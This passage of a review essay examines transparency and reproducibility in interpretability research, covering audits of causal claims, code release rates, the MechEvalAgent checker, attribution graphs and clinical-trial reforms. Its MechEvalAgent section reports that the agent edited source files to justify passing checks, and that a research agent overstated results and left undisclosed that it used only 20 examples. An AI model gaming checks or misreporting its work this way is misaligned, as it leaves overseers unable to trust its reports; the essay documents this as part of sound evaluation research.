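Companies have other reasons not to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new rules made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. According to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company had held back work in which Google's models did worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

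Neither account mentions interpretability papers. DeepMind's interpretability team had published its negative results on SAEs a month earlier, and AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) treated the announcement as important evidence against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. The company was evidently willing to release bad news about a research method, but that is weak evidence of how it would treat an interpretability study that exposed a flaw in Gemini, its commercial model.

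Unpublished results about closed models are the most serious loss, because outsiders can't repeat the experiments. These results aren't necessarily wasted, since the company may use them to fix its model, and some may be too dangerous to publish in full. Publishing six months late does less harm than never publishing, though other teams may spend those months on an approach the company already knows doesn't work. A follow-up of fellowship projects wouldn't detect any of these withheld results, and outsiders could count them only if the company opened its internal project records.

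## Audits of what papers report

A published result can be unusable if the paper leaves out information readers need to judge it. Researchers can check for such omissions with a coding audit, in which they read a set of papers and record what each one states.

### How a coding audit works

The auditors first choose a sample of papers. A random sample lets them estimate how common a problem is across the field, while a hand-picked one shows only that the problem exists. They then write a rubric that lists the questions, the allowed answers to each (called codes), and rules for doubtful cases. At least two coders apply the rubric without seeing each other's answers, and the auditors measure how well the coders agree.

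If two coders each label 80% of papers "incomplete" at random, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Auditors therefore report Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Mahale applied to circuits. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A low kappa can mean that the rubric is vague, that the papers are vague, or that one coder is stricter than the other.

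Even a perfect audit covers only what the researchers wrote down. They may have run a control and not mentioned it.

### Validating an explanation and identifying a cause

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited papers that make causal claims, such as that a circuit produces a behaviour. They looked for identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to single out one cause. Economists routinely state such assumptions. To claim that a training scheme raised wages, for example, they may have to argue that the people who joined would otherwise have earned about as much as those who didn't, which the size of the wage gap can't establish.

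Activation patching has the same problem. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence with unrelated names, patches in component A's activity from the Mary and John sentence, and the model answers "Mary" again. The patch gets a perfect score, which shows that A's activity is enough to restore the behaviour. But another component, B, may be able to do the same job. Patching B would then score just as well, so the score doesn't identify A as the mechanism.

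A second experiment, which removes A from the normal run, helps to separate the possibilities:

| How the model works | Restore A alone | Remove A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only A does the job | Behaviour returns | Behaviour stops |
| Either A or B is enough | Behaviour returns | Behaviour continues |
| Both A and B are needed | Behaviour doesn't return | Behaviour stops |

A researcher who only restores A can't tell the first case from the second, and one who only removes A can't tell the first from the third. GPT-2 small resembles the second case because it has backup name movers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) recommends running both tests, but adds that claiming a mechanism is the only one also requires ruling out other routes.

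Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind most patching claims: the circuit includes every route that matters, the patch does not activate a normally dormant route (as in the subspace illusion), and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. Other methods rest on different assumptions. For example, explaining a behaviour with a single SAE feature assumes that the feature is one of the model's basic units, and the experiments by Leask and colleagues are evidence against this.

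### Ten papers

The main audit by Lin and Liu covers ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a simpler causal model. The sample includes the IOI paper and *Towards Monosemanticity*. One coder applied four questions to each paper:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give its basis? | None did. Two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight implied one. |
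| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section for them. Six discussed them partly, and four did not state them. |
| Does the paper test an assumption? | None did fully. Three checked how sensitive the results were, and seven did neither. |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | Wholly in five, partly in three, and not in two. |

The two papers that separated validation from identification were both written to show how validation scores can mislead. One was the subspace paper by Makelov and colleagues.

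Some of Lin and Liu's codes look harsh. They record no test of any assumption in the IOI paper, and they write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the problem of parallel pathways. But Wang and colleagues reported their failed completeness test and the backup name movers, which are parallel pathways. They did not list completeness as an assumption on which their causal claim depended.

The audit also contains factual errors. It describes the IOI study as patching 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. It attributes the features in *Towards Monosemanticity* to GPT-2, but that paper studied a one-layer model. A second coder might have caught these errors. Lin and Liu released their evidence for each paper, so readers can challenge individual codes.

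The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common these omissions are. The finding that no paper had a dedicated section is probably reliable, because a section is easy to spot. The finding that eight of the ten relied at least partly on a validation score depends much more on the coder's judgment.

### Thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu then had two people independently code 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions, which matches the first audit. But without the main text, they could not have found such a section even if every paper had one. The result therefore adds almost nothing to the first audit, although Lin and Liu treat it as their most robust.

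Both coders judged that 19 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, and at least one coder thought so for 26. By the stricter count, this applied to all six SAE papers but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers in that area more careful, but this is a guess based on only the abstracts of a few papers.

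The coders agreed least about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. Their raw agreement was 0.57 and kappa was 0.26. If c is the agreement expected by chance, then

0.26 = (0.57 − c) / (1 − c)

which gives c = (0.57 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) = 0.42. Chance alone would have produced agreement on 12 or 13 of the 30 papers, and the coders agreed on 17.

Neither coder gave any paper the top code, so every paper was either "partial" or "none". Only two sets of counts fit the published agreement and kappa. Either one coder found partial disclosure in 23 papers and the other in 10, or the counts were 20 and 7. In both cases, the same coder chose "partial" in all 13 disagreements, so that coder was consistently more willing to count an informal caveat as disclosure.

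The audit therefore doesn't establish how many papers partly disclose their assumptions, because the figure differs by 43 percentage points depending on the coder. Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement supports their case, because coders would easily recognise a clear statement of assumptions. That is partly right, but a rule about which caveats count might have removed most of the disagreement without any change to the papers. Agreement was even lower when the same 30 records were later recoded, with a kappa of 0.08 against the earlier codes.

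### The proposed disclosure norm

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is false, or state what finding would count against it.
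5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Most of this requires only writing. The fourth requirement could require new experiments, but an author can also meet it with a sentence about what would count as contrary evidence. The IOI paper's list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every route to the answer, with the completeness test beside it, so readers of the list would see that this assumption had partly failed.

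Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, and they reply that a paper without causal claims is exempt. The second is that it is too early for formal rules, and they reply that the norm doesn't impose any particular theory of causation. The third is that authors might paste in standard text, which they concede, and they ask reviewers to watch for it. This last problem seems the most serious, because Lin and Liu supply templates for authors to copy. Readers can still learn from a copied list what to doubt, but they can't tell from it whether the author checked anything.

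### Claims stronger than the method

In a larger audit, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the method and the language of each on a three-step scale. The first step is correlation, and the second is the average effect of an intervention. The third covers what would have happened on a particular input, as well as claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique. Their codebook puts probing on the first step and "encodes" on the third, so a researcher who trains a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a property has overclaimed by two steps.

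The language was stronger than the method justified in 99 of the 185 scorable claims, or 53.5%. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied papers. Claims in abstracts were no more inflated than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the inflation.

Language models did the coding, and the result depends heavily on which model was used and how. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the 53.5% figure in an interactive session with human oversight, but with a fixed prompt it found inflated language in only 41.9% of claims. Across seven models that used the fixed prompt, the rate ranged from 34% to 66%. Their agreement about the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two coders. This was below the 0.6 threshold the team had set in advance.

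The result also depends on what "encodes" means. The codebook places the word on the highest step, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers classes "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the lowest step. A probing paper that uses the word therefore counts as making the largest possible error under the codebook but no error under the checklist. The coders also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes".

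The rate fell to 47% when the team stopped counting 12 claims that looked inflated only because of conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Joshi and colleagues warn against treating any of these rates as a sign that the findings are unreliable. One paper they used as an example of very strong language had been replicated by several groups.

### Explanations that nobody tried on people

Larger reviews cover explainable AI, a broad field that includes methods for explaining a model's decisions to the people affected by them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers in a database of published work and preprints. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these, judged 16 off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested explanations on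 people. Those 128 papers are 54% of the relevant papers they read and 0.7% of the full set.

The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study", or a paper that described its participants only in the main text. The full set also includes papers that apply an existing method and make no new claim about how well people understand it.

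Nauta, Trienes and colleagues found a much higher rate in an older review, for which they read the papers themselves. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study. Only 23% of those studies used experts in the relevant field, so about 5% of all the papers included a study with experts.

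A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Researchers can pick such examples, so readers can't tell from them how often the method fails. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation. The share with only anecdotes fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Most of these papers predate current work on language models, so the figures are a historical baseline, not an estimate for mechanistic interpretability.

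Testing on people also answers only some questions. Nauta and colleagues distinguish between how reasonable an explanation seems to a person and how correctly it describes the model. People can find a false explanation persuasive, or a correct one absurd because the model itself is bad. Researchers can test the claim that certain heads in GPT-2 small copy names by intervening on those heads, so a user study would add little. But a user study is essential for a claim that an explanation helps doctors notice a model's mistakes.

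The quality of the human tests matters too. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers with such tests did not report how many people took part. Others compared their explanation with an obviously bad one, or only asked participants whether they found it explainable.

### Ratings of whole methods

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) rated four families of methods against three scientific standards. An interpretation is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, predictive if it can anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and reproducible if it holds across runs and on unfamiliar inputs. This sense of "reproducible" is closer to replication than to rerunning the original code.

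| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the answer improves, which makes the explanation easy to test. But the concepts often don't transfer to another task.

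No family meets all three standards, but Lee and colleagues made these ratings in a position paper, without a rubric, a sample of papers or a second rater. The table also leaves out activation patching and circuit discovery, and some of its ratings are too broad. The "No" for SAEs fits the evidence that many features change with the training seed, but not the finding that the more important features tend to reappear. Falsifiability also depends more on the claim than on the method. "This head attends to the previous token" is easy to disprove even though it is about attention, while "this feature is related to honesty" is hard to disprove with any method.

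### Which omissions matter

A result is unusable if the paper omits a detail that could reverse the conclusion and that readers can't recover. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) gives examples from experiments that switch off one SAE feature and measure how much the model's output changes.

A feature can be active at hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure its effect at the token where it is most active, which depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same starting weights, changing one training choice in each. A given feature was most active at the same token in two of these SAEs only 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% expected by chance, so a comparison of two SAEs usually compares different tokens as well. When Noël measured all six at the same tokens, the apparent difference between SAEs in which features mattered fell from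 7.6% of the total variation to about zero.

Noël then checked five well-known SAE papers. None fully reported where the measurements were taken, though one mentioned a single hand-picked token. Noël had left the same detail out of an earlier draft because where to measure had not seemed like a choice.

Two other details can reverse a result. The first is whether researchers report the raw effect of switching off a feature or the effect per unit of disturbance, since switching off a strongly active feature disturbs the model more than switching off a weak one. Noël compared a trained SAE's rarest features with matched features from a random SAE. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones by the raw measure and 1.69 times by the adjusted measure. The second detail is whether researchers include the special token at the start of a text. Including it changed one released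 SAE's score for explained variation from a good 0.86 to −3.5, which is worse than always predicting the average.

For circuits, Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation:

- the size of the parts, such as whole heads or single neurons
- whether to change a part's whole output, one connection, or an entire path
- what replaces the original activity
- which tokens to change
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to an altered one
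- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without all six, plus the prompts and the output measure. For example, a drop in performance to zero means that the circuit passed the test if the researchers removed it, but failed if they removed everything else.

Released code can supply many of these details if it is complete, but *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a repository that lacks the code for an attack whose results appear in the accompanying paper.

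Omitting identification assumptions usually does less damage than omitting settings. If a paper describes its patching experiment fully but calls the result "the mechanism", a reader can ignore that phrase and still use the finding that the patch changed the output. The omission becomes serious when someone acts on the stronger claim, for example by disabling a circuit and assuming the model can no longer perform the behaviour.

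Other omissions are minor. A paper doesn't need a section headed "Identification Assumptions" if it states and tests them elsewhere, and "the circuit" may just mean the one the researchers found. Noël also lists details that change the size of an effect but not its direction, such as how the researchers sampled the features and whether the SAE contains near-duplicates. Readers need these details to compare effect sizes across papers, but not to learn whether switching off a feature has more effect than switching off a random one.

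## Running released code, and what is not released

Released code is useful only if it downloads, runs and covers the experiments in the paper. Interpretability researchers often need the trained components as well, because retraining an SAE from the published recipe may not reproduce the feature the paper describes.

### Release rates

No one seems to have counted how many interpretability papers release their code, data and trained components. *Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of explainable language processing, comes closest with a remark that many projects shared their code but far fewer shared their datasets. Counts exist for machine learning in general, but they differ a lot.

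Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

That count relies on self-reports in the papers. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, tried to download the code. For the 2024 editions of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which both studies cover, a language model picked out 7,482 likely code links. Of these, 5,564 led to a repository that could be downloaded, and 4,405 of those contained code for training or testing a model. That is 49% of the 8,967 accepted papers. The gap between 49% and 69% overstates how many papers failed to release promised code, because the 8,967 include theoretical papers and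 the language model sometimes picked links to other people's tools. Only about 20% of the papers came with trained weights.

Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked decline in code sharing in 2025 at all the conferences they studied, but in their tables the rate for these three conferences is again 49%. The clearest fall was at ICCV, a computer vision conference, where the rate dropped from 48% in 2023 to 41% in 2025.

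The share of papers with available code also depends on when someone counts. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) collects figures for NeurIPS 2019. Code was available for 38.8% of submissions according to their authors, 27.7% according to reviewers who checked, and 74.4% of the final papers. In NLP, authors said that 46% of submissions in 2020 and 2021 linked to code, but Magnusson and colleagues estimate the true rate may have been 33%.

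Interpretability could be above or below these rates. Lan and colleagues describe the field as accessible and not heavily dependent on closed academic or industry structures, which should favour sharing. A count would have to record code and trained components separately. NeurIPS asks authors whether they provide open access to their data and code, although reviewers can't reject a paper merely for lacking code. Counting the yes answers would not show whether the trained components are available. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) answers yes, and its code and trained SAEs are both public. Korznikov and colleagues also answered yes, but promised their SAEs only "upon acceptance". *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) answers yes too, but notes that a link to the SAEs would have revealed who wrote the paper.

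Missing code doesn't always prevent reimplementation. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Edward Raff, who tried to reimplement 255 machine learning papers without looking at any released code. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of them, and the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Released code isn't always usable, either. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) examined 477 links to replication materials and found that 17% had problems: 19 were broken or private, and 64 led to material that was incomplete or wouldn't run.

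Coakley and colleagues also estimate that 64% of AI papers from 2024 are reproducible, but they base this on only 22 reproduction attempts from an earlier study, which shares an author with theirs. The attempts succeeded for 6 of 7 papers with open code and data and for 5 of 15 with open data alone. With so few attempts, the true rate for papers with both could be anywhere from 49% to 97%. The release rates are much more reliable than the reproducibility rate derived from them.

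### MechEvalAgent

Interpretability has one direct test of released code. In February 2026, *The Story is Not the Science*, by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability research by running its code. The team tried it on 30 research outputs, but people had written only ten of these, and an AI research agent had produced the rest. Ten of the AI-produced outputs repeated known results, such as the IOI circuit, and the other ten explored open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm.

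MechEvalAgent, which is built on the coding tool Claude Code, works through each output in five steps:

1. It gathers the plan, the report, the code and the data. For human-written work, it takes the goals, methods and claims from the paper.
2. It compares the conclusions with the recorded results, and checks whether the report justifies its choices and gives any measure of uncertainty.
3. It runs each block of code and checks whether the block works, does the computation described, repeats another block, or serves no purpose.
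4. In a fresh session, without seeing the report, it repeats the experiments from the plan and the code. A separate agent then checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the originals and support the same conclusions.
5. It tries up to three times to find a new model or new data on which the finding still holds.

Each checklist item is marked pass or fail. The team ran the whole evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time. Three authors also applied the checklists by hand, with one author checking each output.

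Over 90% of the outputs had at least one reproducibility failure, and on average 60% of the checks on code execution failed. The human reviewers found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and raised 51 more. If all 51 are genuine, the reviewers found 63% of the 138 known problems and the agent found 86%.

The count of 51 needs some caution because averages in the paper's appendix imply about 137 extra problems across the 30 outputs, perhaps because the two counts use different units. The experts rated the agent's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they had also helped to build the agent. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access to them.

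Running the code improved agreement with the human reviewers. The full system agreed with them on over 80% of items, compared with about 45% for a version that could read the code but not run it and for another that saw only the report. Both of these cut-down versions marked too many items as failed.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had more success with reading alone. It collected 7,553 user-reported problems with the code of 1,149 machine learning papers and asked AI agents to predict them without running anything. Allowed ten guesses per paper, the best agent made at least one guess related to a real complaint for about 90% of the ICLR 2026 papers, but its guesses exactly matched only 25% of the complaints. The greater success may be because pointing to roughly the right area is easier than deciding whether each item passes.

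In more than half of those complaints, the set-up was wrong but nothing crashed. A reviewer who checks only that the code runs would miss such errors.

### What the 90% counts

An output counted as a reproducibility failure if it failed any one of up to 11 items in any of three runs. This rule is very strict. Suppose that an output deserves to pass every item, but each run has a 5% chance of wrongly failing each one. If these mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in 33 verdicts would be

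1 − 0.95³³ = 82%

If an item failed only when at least two of the three runs failed it, the figure would be 8%. The real runs agreed more than this: for most items, all three gave the same verdict on over 90% of outputs. With 11 items, that still allows about one split verdict per output, and every split counted as a failure. When Bai and colleagues used majority voting instead, more items passed and agreement with the human reviewers rose to 89.4%. Missing measures of uncertainty and problems with code execution were still the most common failures.

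Some failures also have little bearing on whether a result is right. Two of the four execution items cover redundant or irrelevant code. AI agents often copy a block of code to run it on a new input, where a person would write a reusable function, and MechEvalAgent marked this as a failure. The human reviewers agreed with it about redundancy only 30–40% of the time. Many of the crashes came from missing packages or arrays of the wrong shape, and the research agent had often fixed them a few blocks later.

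Two of the human-written repositories show how much the harm can vary. In one, on how language models track what characters believe, a notebook wouldn't open because its file lacked closing brackets, which a user could fix in minutes. The other, on erasing concepts from models, lacked the code for its probing experiments and its attacks, so nobody can check those results without writing that code themselves.

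Some of the AI-generated outputs had worse problems that didn't cause crashes. In one report on the IOI task, the research agent wrote that what it found "strongly supports" the proposed circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning that it favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another output, a score of 0.66 became 0.72 on rerunning because the agent had used only the first 20 examples, which it hadn't disclosed.

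### The human-written repositories

The ten human-written repositories passed 78.9% of their checks, only slightly more than the AI-generated outputs, which passed 75.0% on known results and 75.7% on open questions. The clearest difference was in reporting uncertainty, a check that six of the ten human projects passed and none of the 20 AI-generated ones did. But every failure to generalise came from a human repository, partly because their demonstration code was often written for one model design.

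Bai and colleagues don't report a separate failure rate for human work, but their 90% figure implies a minimum. If more than 90% of the 30 outputs failed, at most two passed, so at least eight of the ten human repositories failed something. Given the scoring rule, this is weak evidence about how many of the repositories' findings are wrong, and ten chosen repositories can't establish a failure rate for the field.

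A human reviewer needed 3.35 hours on average for each of these repositories, and MechEvalAgent needed about one. Checking that the code runs and matches the paper therefore takes little time compared with the months that another team might spend building on it. A missing script is avoidable waste, since the researchers must have had the code when they ran the experiment.

### What outsiders need to check a company's finding

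None of this works for a finding about the inside of a closed model. To repeat such an experiment, outsiders would need:

- the model's weights, or some other way to read and change its internal activity
- the SAEs, probes, steering vectors or other components that the company trained
- the exact prompts and the rules for scoring the answers
- the code and its settings

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model that gives users its internal states, and none since the early models GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of any token the user chooses. Open weights are enough for many interpretability questions, but explaining how training produced a mechanism may also require the training data and copies of the model saved during training.

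*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network's released code, points out that a program's behaviour depends on inputs and operating conditions that the code doesn't contain. Outsiders also can't confirm that the company runs the code it released.

### Attribution graphs and their open substitute

Anthropic's attribution graphs show how much outsiders can do without the original model. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 to trace how a language model produces a particular next token.

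The method uses transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reproduces the activity it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input to one of the model's MLP blocks and predicts the block's output, using a few active features. With transcoders at every layer, researchers can follow influence from feature to feature. They first hold the attention patterns, and the factors by which the model rescales its activity, at their values for the prompt in question. The input to each feature is then a simple sum:

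input to t = Σ a(s) × w(s,t) + contributions from tokens and errors + a constant

Here a(s) is the activity of an earlier feature s, and the weight w(s,t) is how strongly s feeds into t. Each product a(s)w(s,t) is the strength of one arrow in the graph, so a feature with an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. The errors are whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

The graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. If much of the influence comes from the error terms, the graph may also miss important parts of the mechanism.

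The method for drawing attribution graphs had no public implementation when Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) began work on *circuit-tracer*. This free library draws the graphs for open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work on such circuits. The user supplies a model, a set of transcoders and a single prompt, and the library computes the graph and removes the weak connections. The user can then change a feature's activity and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. People who don't write code can do this on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features. Two of the four developers work at Anthropic, and the other two built the library as Anthropic fellows, so the company helped outsiders examine its own method.

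With circuit-tracer, outsiders can test whether the graphs predict the effects of interventions and measure how much of a model's behaviour ends up in the error terms. They can't check a particular graph of Claude. Publishing Claude's transcoders would help little, because outsiders would have no activations from Claude to feed into them. If researchers find a similar mechanism in an open model, the finding about Claude becomes more plausible. If they don't, the models may differ, or the researchers may have looked in the wrong place. The second explanation probably accounts for the null result on introspection in Llama.

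The library also needs trained transcoders, and training them takes a lot of computing. Hanna and colleagues use Gemma 2 2B as an example. Google DeepMind had already released transcoders for that model in Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection made up mostly of SAEs. With a shared collection like this, teams don't have to train their own, and they can all examine exactly the same features. But they also share its flaws, so papers that use the same set of SAEs are not independent tests of SAEs.

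### Remote access to model internals

Open weights are little use to a researcher whose computer can't run the model. NDIF, a computing service for researchers, hosts large open-weight models and lets users read and change the models' internal activity over the internet. When the circuit-tracer paper came out, Hanna and colleagues expected their library to support NDIF "soon". The library already ran small models on Google Colab, where users also don't need their own hardware.

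NDIF provides hardware for running models that anyone can already download, so it doesn't give researchers access to closed models. In principle, a company could offer the same kind of service for a closed model by running experiments that outside researchers submit and sending back the results without releasing the weights. It might return only summary scores, such as how much an intervention changed the output, because large amounts of raw activations could help a competitor copy the model.

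Researchers would still have to trust that the hosted model was the one in the paper, which is the same problem as with X's code. They could reduce the doubt by using the service to reproduce the published numbers before trying new prompts or control experiments. This would catch an accidental mix-up between versions, though not a company determined to deceive.

### Reasons for withholding

The case for withholding is strongest for the weights. Anyone with a copy can train away a model's safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back. The weights are also the company's main product. Interpretability findings can add to the risk, since locating what makes a model refuse harmful requests also shows an attacker what to switch off.

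Commercial secrecy is a poorer reason for withholding a method. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that withholding code gains a company only a little time if the paper has enough detail for a competitor to reimplement the work, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value. Their argument is persuasive for a new algorithm, such as a better way to train SAEs, but it fails for a claim about Claude, because a critic couldn't rebuild Claude from even a complete description. Hicsonmez and colleagues also reject two common excuses, that researchers had no time to tidy the code and that the person who wrote it has left.

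Prompts, scoring rules and results for individual examples take little work to release and reveal little about the weights. However, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards could help attackers. Published test prompts can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the test and behave differently. In both cases, the company could share the prompts privately with a few outside researchers.

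A company that withholds harmless prompts and individual results is usually wasting research, because it could have released them with little effort. Keeping weights private is not necessarily wasteful. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that reviewers who can't rerun an experiment at least check its logs and recompute its scores.

### Unchecked results and false results

A finding that outsiders can't check may still be true, but readers have less reason to rely on it than on one that has survived a check. Suppose that 70 of 100 findings are true, and that outside tests expose 20 of the 30 false ones without rejecting any true ones. Of the 80 findings that survive, 70 are true, or about 88%. If nobody can run the tests, the share stays at 70%.

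One example is Google DeepMind's caveat that the vector Anthropic subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 might itself have carried some misalignment. Outsiders can't test this by running more controls on Sonnet 4.5. They can build similar vectors in open-weight models that had no hidden misalignment, subtract them, and see how often misaligned behaviour appears. If it rarely does, the original explanation becomes more likely, though still unconfirmed for Claude.

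## Measured effects of reform in clinical trials and psychology

Medicine and psychology had trouble with missing results, vague reports and unusable code long before interpretability did, and both fields have tried to fix these problems. Few of their reforms began as experiments. A government or journal usually applied a new rule to everyone at once, so researchers have had to compare studies from before and after the rule, or journals with and without it. Something other than the rule may explain any difference they find.

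### Trial registration

When researchers register a clinical trial, they enter its plan in a public database. The plan names the primary outcome, the measure they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. Others can then see that the trial exists, even if it never appears in a journal. Registration also makes it harder for researchers to measure a dozen outcomes and present whichever one improved as the primary outcome.

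*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) analysed 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Thirty were published before 2000 and 25 from 2000 onwards. Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

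The share of trials that showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome fell from 17 of 30 (57%) to 2 of 25 (8%). One trial in each period found harm, and the rest found no significant effect.

Registration could have caused the drop by preventing researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to make that their main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 trials (48–56%), depending on whether the two successful trials are among the 12. That is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

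Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with another effective treatment, since about 60% used a placebo in both periods. Funding from drug companies should have had the opposite effect on results. They took more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, which would reduce the added benefit of a new treatment. NHLBI had also become more involved in designing and running the trials.

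The type of primary outcome also changed. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials had an intermediate primary outcome, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Intermediate outcomes are often easier to improve than the number of deaths or heart attacks. But this change can't explain the whole drop in the share of trials with a benefit, because that share also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events.

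A bigger problem is the timing of registration. At least 12 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the US register, ClinicalTrials.gov, so researchers could only have registered them partway through. Late registration still limits the choice of outcome if nobody has seen the results yet, but the reform most people have in mind is registration before a trial starts.

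The trials' registration status changes exactly at the year 2000, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around that time. Kaplan and Irvin say their design shows an association but does not allow a causal conclusion.

Registration also spread slowly. *Registration of published randomized trials* combined 19 studies covering 5,144 trials and estimated that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. A register entry does little to stop researchers from changing their outcomes if nobody compares it with the paper. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) made this comparison for late-stage trials in high-impact journals. In 74% of them, the results on the register and in the paper differed in at least one respect, though a single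 difference may be minor.

### Legal duties to post results

A law can require researchers to post their results on the register, so that publication does not depend on a journal's interest or the researchers' enthusiasm. Under a 2007 US law, researchers running certain trials must do this within a year of the last participant's final measurement for the primary outcome. People disagreed for a decade about which trials the law covered, until a regulation that took effect in 2017 settled the question. The regulation also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to fine offenders more than $10,000 a day.

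In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report under the new rules by September 2019. Of these, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time, and 2,686 (63.8%) had reported at all. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as universities and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. DeVito and colleagues suggest that sponsors ignored the law because regulators did not appear to enforce it. If the FDA imposed the fine of $10,000 a day, a sponsor would owe $3.65 million for a trial one year overdue.

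A legal duty to report results may help even when it is poorly enforced. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* examined overdue trials on the same register, almost none of which were legally required to post results there. About 90% had no results on the register in October 2020, compared with 36% in DeVito and colleagues' sample. The comparison is rough, because the US sample includes many companies and the British universities may have published their results elsewhere.

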